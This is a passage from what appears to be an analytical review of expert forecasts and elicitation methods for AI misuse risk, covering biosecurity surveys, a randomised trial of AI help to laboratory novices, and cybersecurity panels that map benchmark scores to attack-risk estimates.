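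Righetti estimates the additional harm at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, and argues that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. This is a useful attempt to quantify a company's threshold, but his figure is an average over years, most with no deaths and a rare few with a great many. A company would have to decide whether its definition covers a small chance of severe harm and, if so, how small a chance.

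### Broad surveys of AI risk

Most surveys of AI risk ask much broader questions than which capabilities would raise it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from MIT, covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

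Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. They estimated the chance at 21 percent for "weapons and cyberattacks" and 21.5 percent for "dangerous capabilities". Both estimates were about 12 percent under a scenario in which governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

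These numbers are far higher than those in FRI's biology survey, where a baseline of 0.3 percent a year comes to only about 1.5 percent over five years. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. The Delphi category ranges from national autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors with ordinary AI tools, and the study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime may already cost several times $100 billion each year, so an expert could give a high answer based on financial losses alone.

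The lower levels of the scale also caused problems. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called one question "severely flawed". The panellist calculated that a year's unemployment for just 200 graphic designers would count as substantial harm, even if AI benefited everyone else.

The ranking is some help to someone choosing a test scenario. A large international panel placed weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, which supports spending money on testing for them. When experts named their three greatest concerns, 27 percent chose "weapons and cyberattacks", more than chose any other risk.

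The order within the list means little, though. On the five-point severity scale, the top three risks all scored 3.49, the fourth 3.47 and the fifth 3.44. Different people also rated different risks, with 34 to 163 raters for each, so a gap between two risks may reflect who rated them. Testing a single model could not measure two of the top five, competition between developers and the centralisation of power.

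The ranking also does not indicate which attacker to assume or which bottleneck a model might remove. An evaluator told that weapons and cyberattacks are a grave risk must still choose between testing for a state laboratory and testing for a novice, and a test for one may be useless for the other. The study's categories also overlap, so AI help with a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. An evaluator cannot simply combine the probabilities either. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 percent likely, but according to the study, the outcomes are probably correlated, and it did not ask for a combined figure.

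FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes closer to a conditional design. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public who answer regular surveys. In the ninth survey, which ran in May and June 2026, forecasters compared a world of slow AI progress with one of rapid progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports. In the slow world AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

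| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The last two rows show the fivefold increase that FRI highlights. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a tiny base. FRI says only that the scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. This is fair, because a world with rapid AI progress would differ from one with slow progress in far more than AI's abilities. The scenarios are also much too broad to determine which test result should trigger a safeguard.

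A reader can't easily turn the table into one overall risk, either, because that would need a probability for each scenario. An earlier LEAP survey asked what share of panellists would eventually say that the world most resembled each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress. FRI first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and corrected the wording after readers objected.

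The same survey asked about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents.

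That order could mislead someone choosing scenarios. If $100 billion is equivalent to about 12,000 deaths, as in Righetti's conversion, then 50 deaths are equivalent to about $0.4 billion. The death toll is therefore by far the easier condition to meet, so the question favours accidents that kill dozens over rare attacks that might kill millions. In the MIT definition of catastrophe, by contrast, the financial condition is easier to meet.

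LEAP's question about cybercrime may be more useful to evaluators because it has a measurable answer. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI will publish the actual figure, though it won't show how much of the losses AI caused.

### Who chooses to answer

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts three earlier surveys on the subject and argues that two had biased methods and the third was too small. FRI's biology survey had more specialists and included laboratory scientists as well as policy researchers. But someone who attends a workshop on AI and biosecurity probably already thinks the subject deserves attention, and biologists who think the danger is exaggerated have less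 reason to go. Comparing the workshop attendees' answers with those of the laboratory faculty would be one way to look for this bias.

The MIT study has a similar problem. Its organisers tracked 826 of their invitations, and 163 of the recipients (20 percent) completed the survey. Other respondents nominated themselves. The study acknowledges that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that asking people only about their own specialty may raise the estimates further.

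LEAP's members are mostly computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. This mix suits a panel on AI progress, but few members are likely to know much about how attackers work. FRI says it usually runs its risk research as separate projects so that it can recruit people with that knowledge.

### Small probabilities and hidden disagreement

FRI's charts put a 95 percent confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how far the median might move with a different sample of experts, not the range of expert opinion. With 46 experts, a standard interval runs roughly from the 16th lowest answer to the 16th highest, so almost a third of the answers could lie any distance below it and almost a third any distance above.

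For rare harms, outlying estimates can matter more than typical ones. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 20 percent. The median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 2 percent. Neither is obviously right, because the median discards a warning that may be well founded and the mean lets one person determine the result. FRI reports medians and the MIT study reports means, which is another reason not to compare their numbers directly. The MIT panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, but its data are public, so anyone can look at the individual answers.

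Righetti's report shows each reviewer's range, and for several factors some of these ranges do not overlap. His group range hides this disagreement because it runs from the median of the reviewers' lower figures to the median of their upper figures. Like averaging percentiles, this method can leave out values that some reviewers thought likely. Even so, the group ranges widen quickly as the factors are multiplied. The upper figure is about ten times the lower one for the number of people with the means, and about a thousand times the lower one for expected deaths.

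Medians for different questions can also be inconsistent with each other, because a different person may give the middle answer each time. Righetti's six experts gave a median annual risk of 0.2 percent at baseline and 0.6 percent in the AI scenario, a threefold rise, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. A single expert could hold both views only by thinking that AI would make epidemics more frequent but much less deadly, so the medians more likely come from different people.

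Expected harm is a mean, so a median can understate it badly. Righetti's central baseline estimate is 2,000 deaths a year, with a 90 percent range from 146 to 35,000. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about four times its median, or around 8,000. A regulator comparing this risk with the cost of a safeguard should use the mean.

Events will reveal little about which forecasts were right. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 86 percent if the true annual risk is 1.5 percent, and 97 percent if it is 0.3 percent, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence for the lower estimate. A forecast of what AI will score on a test, by contrast, can prove wrong within months.

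## Expert forecasts checked against later results

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biology survey estimated risks and also predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The result was known within months. Later that year, a randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory let researchers score another set of biology forecasts. These appear to be the only public cases in which anyone has checked a biology panel's forecasts about AI against results.

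### A test result that came years early

Most experts thought the capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median participant expected AI to beat the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. FRI thinks models had probably met another of the survey's conditions by then as well, by giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

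One result that arrives earlier than forecast does not prove that the forecaster was badly calibrated, because events given a 20 percent chance of happening within a year should happen in that time one time in five. But participants in FRI's 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad, so a general tendency to expect slow progress on tests is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

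The error matters because safeguards take time to build. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the panel's date would have started years too late.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran its trial from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

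Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks, three of which were core tasks. The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which samples came from people with AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

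Before the results were in, FRI had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups.

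Chance could explain the panel's error for the group without AI, but not for the group with AI. If each novice without AI really had a 12 percent chance of finishing, five or fewer out of 76 would finish about 9 percent of the time. If each novice with AI had a 27 percent chance, four or fewer out of 77 would finish less than one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, a count that low would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time.

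Dropouts don't explain the low success rates either. Hong and colleagues counted as failures 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. But even if all nine successes came from the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 64 in each group, the rates would rise only to about 6 percent with AI and 8 percent without.

The trial is a weaker check on uplift, which depends on the comparison between the groups. The panel's median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, but there were only nine successes, so the 95 percent interval is wide (0.24 to 2.62) and includes the panel's figure.

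Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of that group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32, with a 95 percent range of 0.69 to 2.35. The panel's figure is near the top of that range. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish with AI's help, and probably wrong about how much difference AI would make.

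The trial's designers had been even more optimistic. After consulting experts and running pilots, they planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. With better estimates of the baseline, the team would have known that it needed more participants or more time.

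Expectations about the individual tasks were also wrong. Researchers had expected one of the three core tasks to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it was by far the easiest, and more than half of the group without AI completed it. The other two were harder than expected.

### Which forecasters came closest

The superforecasters were closest on both rates and the virologists were furthest off. FRI suggests that forecasting skill may matter more than knowledge of the field when predicting a trial, but it doesn't consider one noisy result conclusive.

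None of the four differences between groups that FRI tested was statistically significant. FRI compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, on each of the two rates. The virologists' higher forecast for the group with AI came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.065. These tests compare averages, so they are not ideal for judging a gap between medians.

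FRI also drew repeated random samples from its respondents to see how often the order of the groups' medians would change. In more than 75 percent of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. FRI calls this order robust, which seems too strong if nearly a quarter of the samples may have given a different one. A larger panel would help only to a limited extent, because everyone was predicting the same trial. If the novices in that trial had been unusually able, the virologists might have been the most accurate group.

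The ranking also depends on which quantity is compared. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply that it would raise it by a third. The virologists' ratio is almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. Their main mistake was to overestimate novices, perhaps because experienced laboratory workers forget how hard the work was to learn. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed, and the 1.32 is uncertain. Still, the trial gives little reason to leave virologists off a panel that estimates uplift.

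FRI scored each forecaster on the 12 questions that the trial resolved. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Questions like these are close to the same-subject seed questions that panels on AI misuse usually lack. But all 12 depend on one group of novices in one laboratory, so a forecaster who overrated novices would get several wrong for the same reason. Calleo identified this problem in the political violence panel.

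### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated what novices could do with it in the laboratory. These errors are compatible because the forecasts were about different steps in the argument that AI raises the risk of an attack. The first step is that a model can answer hard questions well, and the second is that a person can turn those answers into practical success.

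The trial also casts doubt on how the 2025 survey's experts related test scores to danger. They had estimated about the same risk if AI matched top virologists as if it enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task. In mid-2025, AI had done the first but was far from doing the second. Participants in the trial could use o3, the model that had matched the virologists, but only about one in 20 completed a set of tasks that was probably easier.

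Part of the gap arises because experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40 percent of the participants with AI never showed it an image of their work, although an image could have helped the models find mistakes. Participants who used AI more did not do better on the one task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check.

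*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. That comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which shows that people can fail to use much of a model's ability even on tasks that require no laboratory work.

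This benefit is much larger than any in the Active Site trial, which tested models of about the same age. It suggests that AI in mid-2025 was far more useful for answering questions about biology than for doing biology.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that tacit knowledge was only part of the explanation. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill people pick up by doing a job and can't easily put into words. Researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation reread the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, looking closely at a planning step in one of the core tasks. Participants could complete this step at a computer, so AI should have been able to help with it.

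The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the success rate the original count implied. The people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41 percent is probably too high for the rest of the group. SecureBio researchers helped write the virology test, so they have some interest in defending such tests. But the evidence from the notebooks is quite specific, and it means that bad advice caused part of what looked like a lack of manual skill.

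The participants overestimated AI's help much as the forecasters had. Over the eight weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science, so the panel's overestimate may have had little to do with AI in particular.

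When a risk modeller multiplies the estimates for each step together, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the overall estimate may be about right even though its parts are wrong. But once a model passes a test earlier than expected, the modeller will correct the first step and not the second, and the overall estimate will be too high. Asking experts about each step separately makes it easier to find and correct both errors.

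### How much the forecasters changed their minds

The 77 forecasters had predicted the trial's results and also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or deliberately, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, FRI told them the trial's results and asked them to estimate that chance again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

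This is a small change for people who had expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI, but the question covers much more than the trial did. An outbreak could start with a laboratory accident or a trained scientist, and the trial studied neither. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a METR post that the trial directly tested only one threat scenario, novices attempting laboratory work. Models in 2028 will also be much better than those of mid-2025. The forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could achieve in the laboratory notably more than their estimates of outbreak risk, so they seem to have accepted the result but thought it had limited bearing on outbreaks.

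Their answers to other questions suggest that the trial's result might have lowered their estimates more than it did. FRI asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the people with AI succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. By these figures, someone who had expected 27 percent to succeed and then saw 5 percent succeed should have roughly halved their estimate of the risk, but the median fell by a third. The comparison is rough because the hypothetical results were for a later year.

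Either change is much smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a two-hundredfold difference. The trial's results don't help much in choosing between these estimates. The 15 most accurate forecasters began with a median of 0.18 percent and ended at 0.10 percent, somewhat lower than the rest, but they also disagreed widely among themselves.

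METR takes a more favourable view of the trial's influence. It argues that the result was informative because it surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. It also points out that people had disagreed strongly about what novices could do without AI, and that the trial provided a figure, which will serve as a baseline if anyone finds a large uplift in future.

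### Forecasts for later trials

The forecasters changed their minds much more about future trials. After seeing the 2025 results, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7 percent if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. The same panel had expected 27 percent in 2025. For 2026, half the forecasters gave answers between 6 and 7.5 percent, a narrow range given that most of them could not yet have used the models involved. They may have anchored on the 5.2 percent they had just seen.

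In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to repeating the trial. Nobody appears to have published a repeat yet, so the forecast for 2026 is untested. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study can't test that forecast because it involved no laboratory work and used models from 2025.

The forecast may prove too low, though the best available evidence for this is only suggestive. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial, and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new study could find more uplift. If it does, the panel will have first overestimated and then underestimated how much AI helps in the laboratory. However, participants had to complete all three core tasks to count as a success, and better advice on one planning step would not make the other tasks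 easier.

Repeating the study with the same number of people might not show whether the forecasts were right. If each of 77 people had a 7 percent chance of success, two to ten of them could plausibly finish, or about 3 to 13 percent. That range includes the panel's forecasts for both 2026 and 2030. Only a much larger rise, such as to 25 percent, would clearly show that the forecasters had been wrong.

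METR wants researchers to run such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, and an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they will often have test scores for the new model but trial results only for an older one.

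## Cybersecurity panels that turn test results into risk estimates

A developer that can't wait for a trial usually has scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on a new model. Two organisations have asked cybersecurity experts how much more dangerous attackers would become with a model that reached a given result. SaferAI started from benchmark scores, and GovAI from the result of an imagined trial with human hackers.

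### A pilot on one stage of an attack

SaferAI first ran a small pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group attacks a large company for money. SaferAI asked experts about only one stage of the attack. It chose this stage because it depends heavily on programming and good programming benchmarks exist.

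The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. Models that fail the quicker puzzles rarely solve the ones that took longer. The researchers picked five puzzles with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve and estimated the chance that criminals with full use of that model would succeed at the stage. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25 percent, a figure professional forecasters had produced for another study.

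Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. In conversations after the workshop, the organisers found that two people had misread the question, and they dropped those answers.

The remaining experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The higher range involves some extrapolation, because four of the 40 puzzles had taken human teams longer to solve than any puzzle the panel considered.

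These figures depend heavily on the organisers' baseline of a 25 percent chance of success. Some experts gave answers such as 25.1 or 25.5 percent, evidently by adding a little to it. The panel therefore estimated how much AI would change the chance of success and did not check the baseline itself. If the true baseline is 10 percent, the panel's other numbers are probably too high as well.

### Why the two groups disagreed

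The organisers split the experts into two groups so that everyone could speak. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and answer privately, five minutes to discuss one another's answers, and two and a half minutes to revise their own.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were a poor guide to real attacks because each one isolates a single technical problem, while real criminals have to solve many connected problems at once. Group B also thought that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model.

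On the second-hardest puzzle, the three final answers in Group A were 60, 55 and 60 percent, and the two in Group B were both 33 percent. The groups were this small because two people had left early and two had been excluded.

The groups had the same information about the model but disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that compare people with and without AI. The Active Site trial in biology partly supports Group B's caution, because models that had matched expert virologists on a written test gave novices little help in a laboratory. But software can carry out much more of a cyberattack than of a laboratory procedure, so the gap between test and practice may be smaller in cybersecurity.

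Discussion may have widened the gap between the groups. On the second-hardest puzzle, Group A's average rose from 52 to 58 percent after discussion, mainly because one member went from 40 to 55, while Group B's stayed at about 33. The groups already differed before they discussed that puzzle, but they had discussed three easier ones by then, so their private answers were no longer independent. The organisers had also assigned people to groups so as to separate colleagues, not at random, and with so few people, Group B may have started with more sceptics. Collecting everyone's private answers to all five puzzles before any discussion would have shown which explanation was right.

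Discussion helped in at least one case. On the easiest puzzle, a member of Group B first answered 75 percent, far above everyone else's estimate, and then revised it to 30 percent.

The order of the puzzles may also have influenced the answers. The experts worked from the easiest to the hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to give a higher number each time. Some increase is reasonable, since a more capable model should help attackers more, but the pilot's results cannot show how much of any increase came from this inclination instead.

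### What the experts needed to know

During the workshop, the experts kept asking for details that the scenario left out. They wanted to know how well defended the company was, how good the average criminal group was at using AI, and how long the group had to succeed. They also asked whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once in several attempts.

Each of these details could change the answer a lot. Suppose one expert imagines that the criminals have a week and answers 30 percent, while another imagines a year and answers 60. Even if they agree completely about what the model can do, the organisers would record a disagreement about AI, and the average of 45 percent would not be either expert's answer for any particular deadline.

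SaferAI has since made the question more precise. In its methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define a model as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder. They also give experts past incidents and historical rates, and encourage them to consider what else a model with that score could probably do.

This last instruction makes the estimates more realistic but harder to interpret. An expert who follows it estimates the effect of a generally more capable model, as the biology experts probably did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

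### Nine scenarios and one human panel

In December 2025, SaferAI moved from modeling one stage of an attack to modeling whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They sorted possible attacks by actor, target and type of attack. They classified actors on a five-level RAND Corporation scale, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and grouped targets by what attackers want from them, such as money, secrets or the disruption of essential services.

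They then narrowed the list with the help of four cybersecurity experts. The nine scenarios range from amateur fraud to state espionage. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, so that the team could see whether AI helps attackers take on larger victims.

The team also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, which makes sense for a study of AI risk. By the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Because of how the team selected the scenarios, this result is weak evidence of what share of all cybercrime AI makes worse.

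Each model has the same basic form:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts distinguishes two possible effects of AI, drawing in new attackers and letting existing ones work faster. The chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities for several stages of an attack.

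Only one scenario, about mid-level criminals who extort money from small companies, had a human panel. For the other eight, the team used language models to simulate experts, so the finding about seven of the nine scenarios comes mostly from simulated judgment.

For the human panel, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. Each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of these 50 estimates, they had to answer the IDEA protocol's four-part question and give a written reason, which came to 200 numbers per expert in each of two rounds. To limit the work, the team left out any stage that attackers already passed at least 85 percent of the time.

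Between the two rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion. SaferAI says that estimating one scenario this way takes about $10,000 and eight weeks. Panels for all nine scenarios would have cost roughly $90,000, which is not much for a large AI company, but recruiting enough willing experts might be harder than funding the panels.

### Combining the nine experts

To combine the answers, a computer picked one expert at random, with the same chance for each. It drew a value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of total damage that weighted each expert's overall damage estimate equally.

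Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of three factors and another thinks it changes none of them. The computer will produce an eightfold rise half the time and no rise the other half, so the average multiplier is 4.5. If it picked an expert separately for each factor, an eightfold rise would come up only one time in eight, and the average would fall to about 3.4. Keeping each expert's answers together is better because an expert who expects AI to have a large effect on one factor is likely to expect the same of the others.

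Equal weighting also means that a poor estimator counts as much as a good one. Murray and colleagues point out that there are no verifiable data linking benchmark scores to changes in the risk factors, so they could not score the experts' main estimates against true answers.

### What the nine experts disagreed about

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable.

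The experts may really have been less sure how very capable models would affect the number of attacks, but part of the difference is arithmetic. If attackers already pass a stage 60 percent of the time, AI can multiply that chance by at most 1.67, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. Murray and colleagues accept that this limit could explain the whole difference.

The panel was least settled on the quantities, and the total depends on them directly. In the simulated results for AI-assisted attacks, more than three quarters of the outcomes fell below the mean damage, so a small number of very high outcomes had a large effect on the mean.

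The team also checked whether experts knew when they were out of line with the group, by measuring how strongly the width of each expert's ranges was related to the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group average. A score of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges were always wider where the best guess was further from the average, and 0 would mean no connection. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so the connection was usually weak, and some experts were about as confident in their unusual answers as in their ordinary ones.

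Murray and colleagues suggest that experts who are confident but far from the group's average may be overconfident. That is possible, but an expert who knows something the others don't should also be confident and far from the average. The measure also has a built-in bias, because people who give large numbers tend to give wide ranges too, and very large numbers are far from the average. The scores don't measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

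Two experts gave odd answers. One gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability on one risk factor. These could be mistakes, which would not be surprising in a task with hundreds of numbers. Or the second expert may have believed, like Group B in the pilot, that the benchmark was irrelevant to that factor.

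The panel's answers also depended on the benchmark. The team used Cybench for some risk factors and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws, for others. Estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. Experts may have found BountyBench more relevant to real attacks, or the five BountyBench tasks may just have covered a wider range of difficulty. Asking the same experts to estimate one factor from each benchmark would help distinguish between these explanations. If experts do find realistic tasks more informative, evaluators should put more effort into them.

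### How small errors multiply

A model that multiplies many estimates can turn modest errors into large ones. Suppose a building project has to pass six inspections in turn, and the true chance of passing each one, given that it passed the earlier ones, is 80 percent. The chance of passing all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

An estimator who puts each chance at 85 percent gets 0.38, and one who puts each at 75 percent gets 0.18. Each is off by only five points per inspection, but the first one's final answer is more than twice the second's.

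Errors in different directions mostly cancel. If the estimator is five points too high on three inspections and five points too low on the other three, the result is still about 0.26. The danger is errors that all go the same way, which are likely when one person's general view of a technology affects every answer. If that person also overestimates three quantities by 50 percent each, the result grows by another factor of 3.4. Combined with the six probabilities at 85 percent, this makes the total almost five times too high.

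Real effects also compound across stages. A model that raised an attacker's chances from 80 to 85 percent at each of six stages would make the whole attack 44 percent more likely to succeed. This is one of the better arguments for modelling a whole attack, since an evaluator who looked at any one stage might dismiss the change as trivial.

Comparing risk estimates is safer than relying on the totals, because some errors cancel out. If an expert overestimates the damage per attack by the same proportion with and without AI, the error disappears when the analyst divides one total by the other. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and see more value in relative comparisons, such as which risks to address first. This is sensible, although a regulator who wants to limit expected damage to a fixed sum would still need the totals.

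### Is it better to ask about the outcome directly?

One critic has publicly questioned whether SaferAI should break attacks into parts. The critic expected better estimates from showing cybersecurity experts a new model, telling them everything known about its abilities, and asking how much damage it would cause in a year.

The experts would have much more information than a benchmark score, and they could allow for things that simple multiplication leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. Rising losses will lead companies to spend more on defence, the easiest targets will run out, and governments may step in. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed and don't account for profits attracting attackers, and both are serious omissions.

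SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about. They cited older studies in which people gave better estimates when organisers broke a question into parts. They also doubted that direct questions would solve the problem of vague scenarios, because experts asked about total damage may each imagine different circumstances. A defender also could not use a single total to decide which stage of an attack to work on.

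They added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic rightly thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and publishing a total from the organisers' own model would hide that disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers conceded that multiplying the answers together might cancel the gain from asking narrower questions. They would like to ask both narrow and direct questions and use the direct answers to find where the detailed model is unrealistic, but so far they have lacked the time and money.

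In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues had already noted some drawbacks of detail. An expert asked whether a state could break into a network can draw on knowledge of how often states succeed by any route. A model that spells out particular routes will miss some, so its estimate will be too low. Experts may also imagine different methods at different stages, so that the combined estimate describes an attack no one would carry out. SaferAI's rule is to split a step until an expert can estimate each part, but to stop where further splitting would add more error than it removes, which is usually where data on the whole step already exist.

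### Computer worms

GovAI's study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), is useful for this debate because it included both kinds of question. It covers worms that destroy or lock up data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Both relied on very powerful software exploits that had leaked from a US intelligence agency. Halstead and Righetti argue that developing such "elite exploits" is the main obstacle for most would-be attackers.

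They ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, inviting 33 people and paying them an average of about $700 each. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts replied, though two experts answered only a shorter version. When the organisers repeated some of the questions the following winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts took part. The experts were people the organisers could easily reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

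Respondents compared two situations. In the baseline, AI improved no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. The AI developers had also released their models openly and without safeguards.

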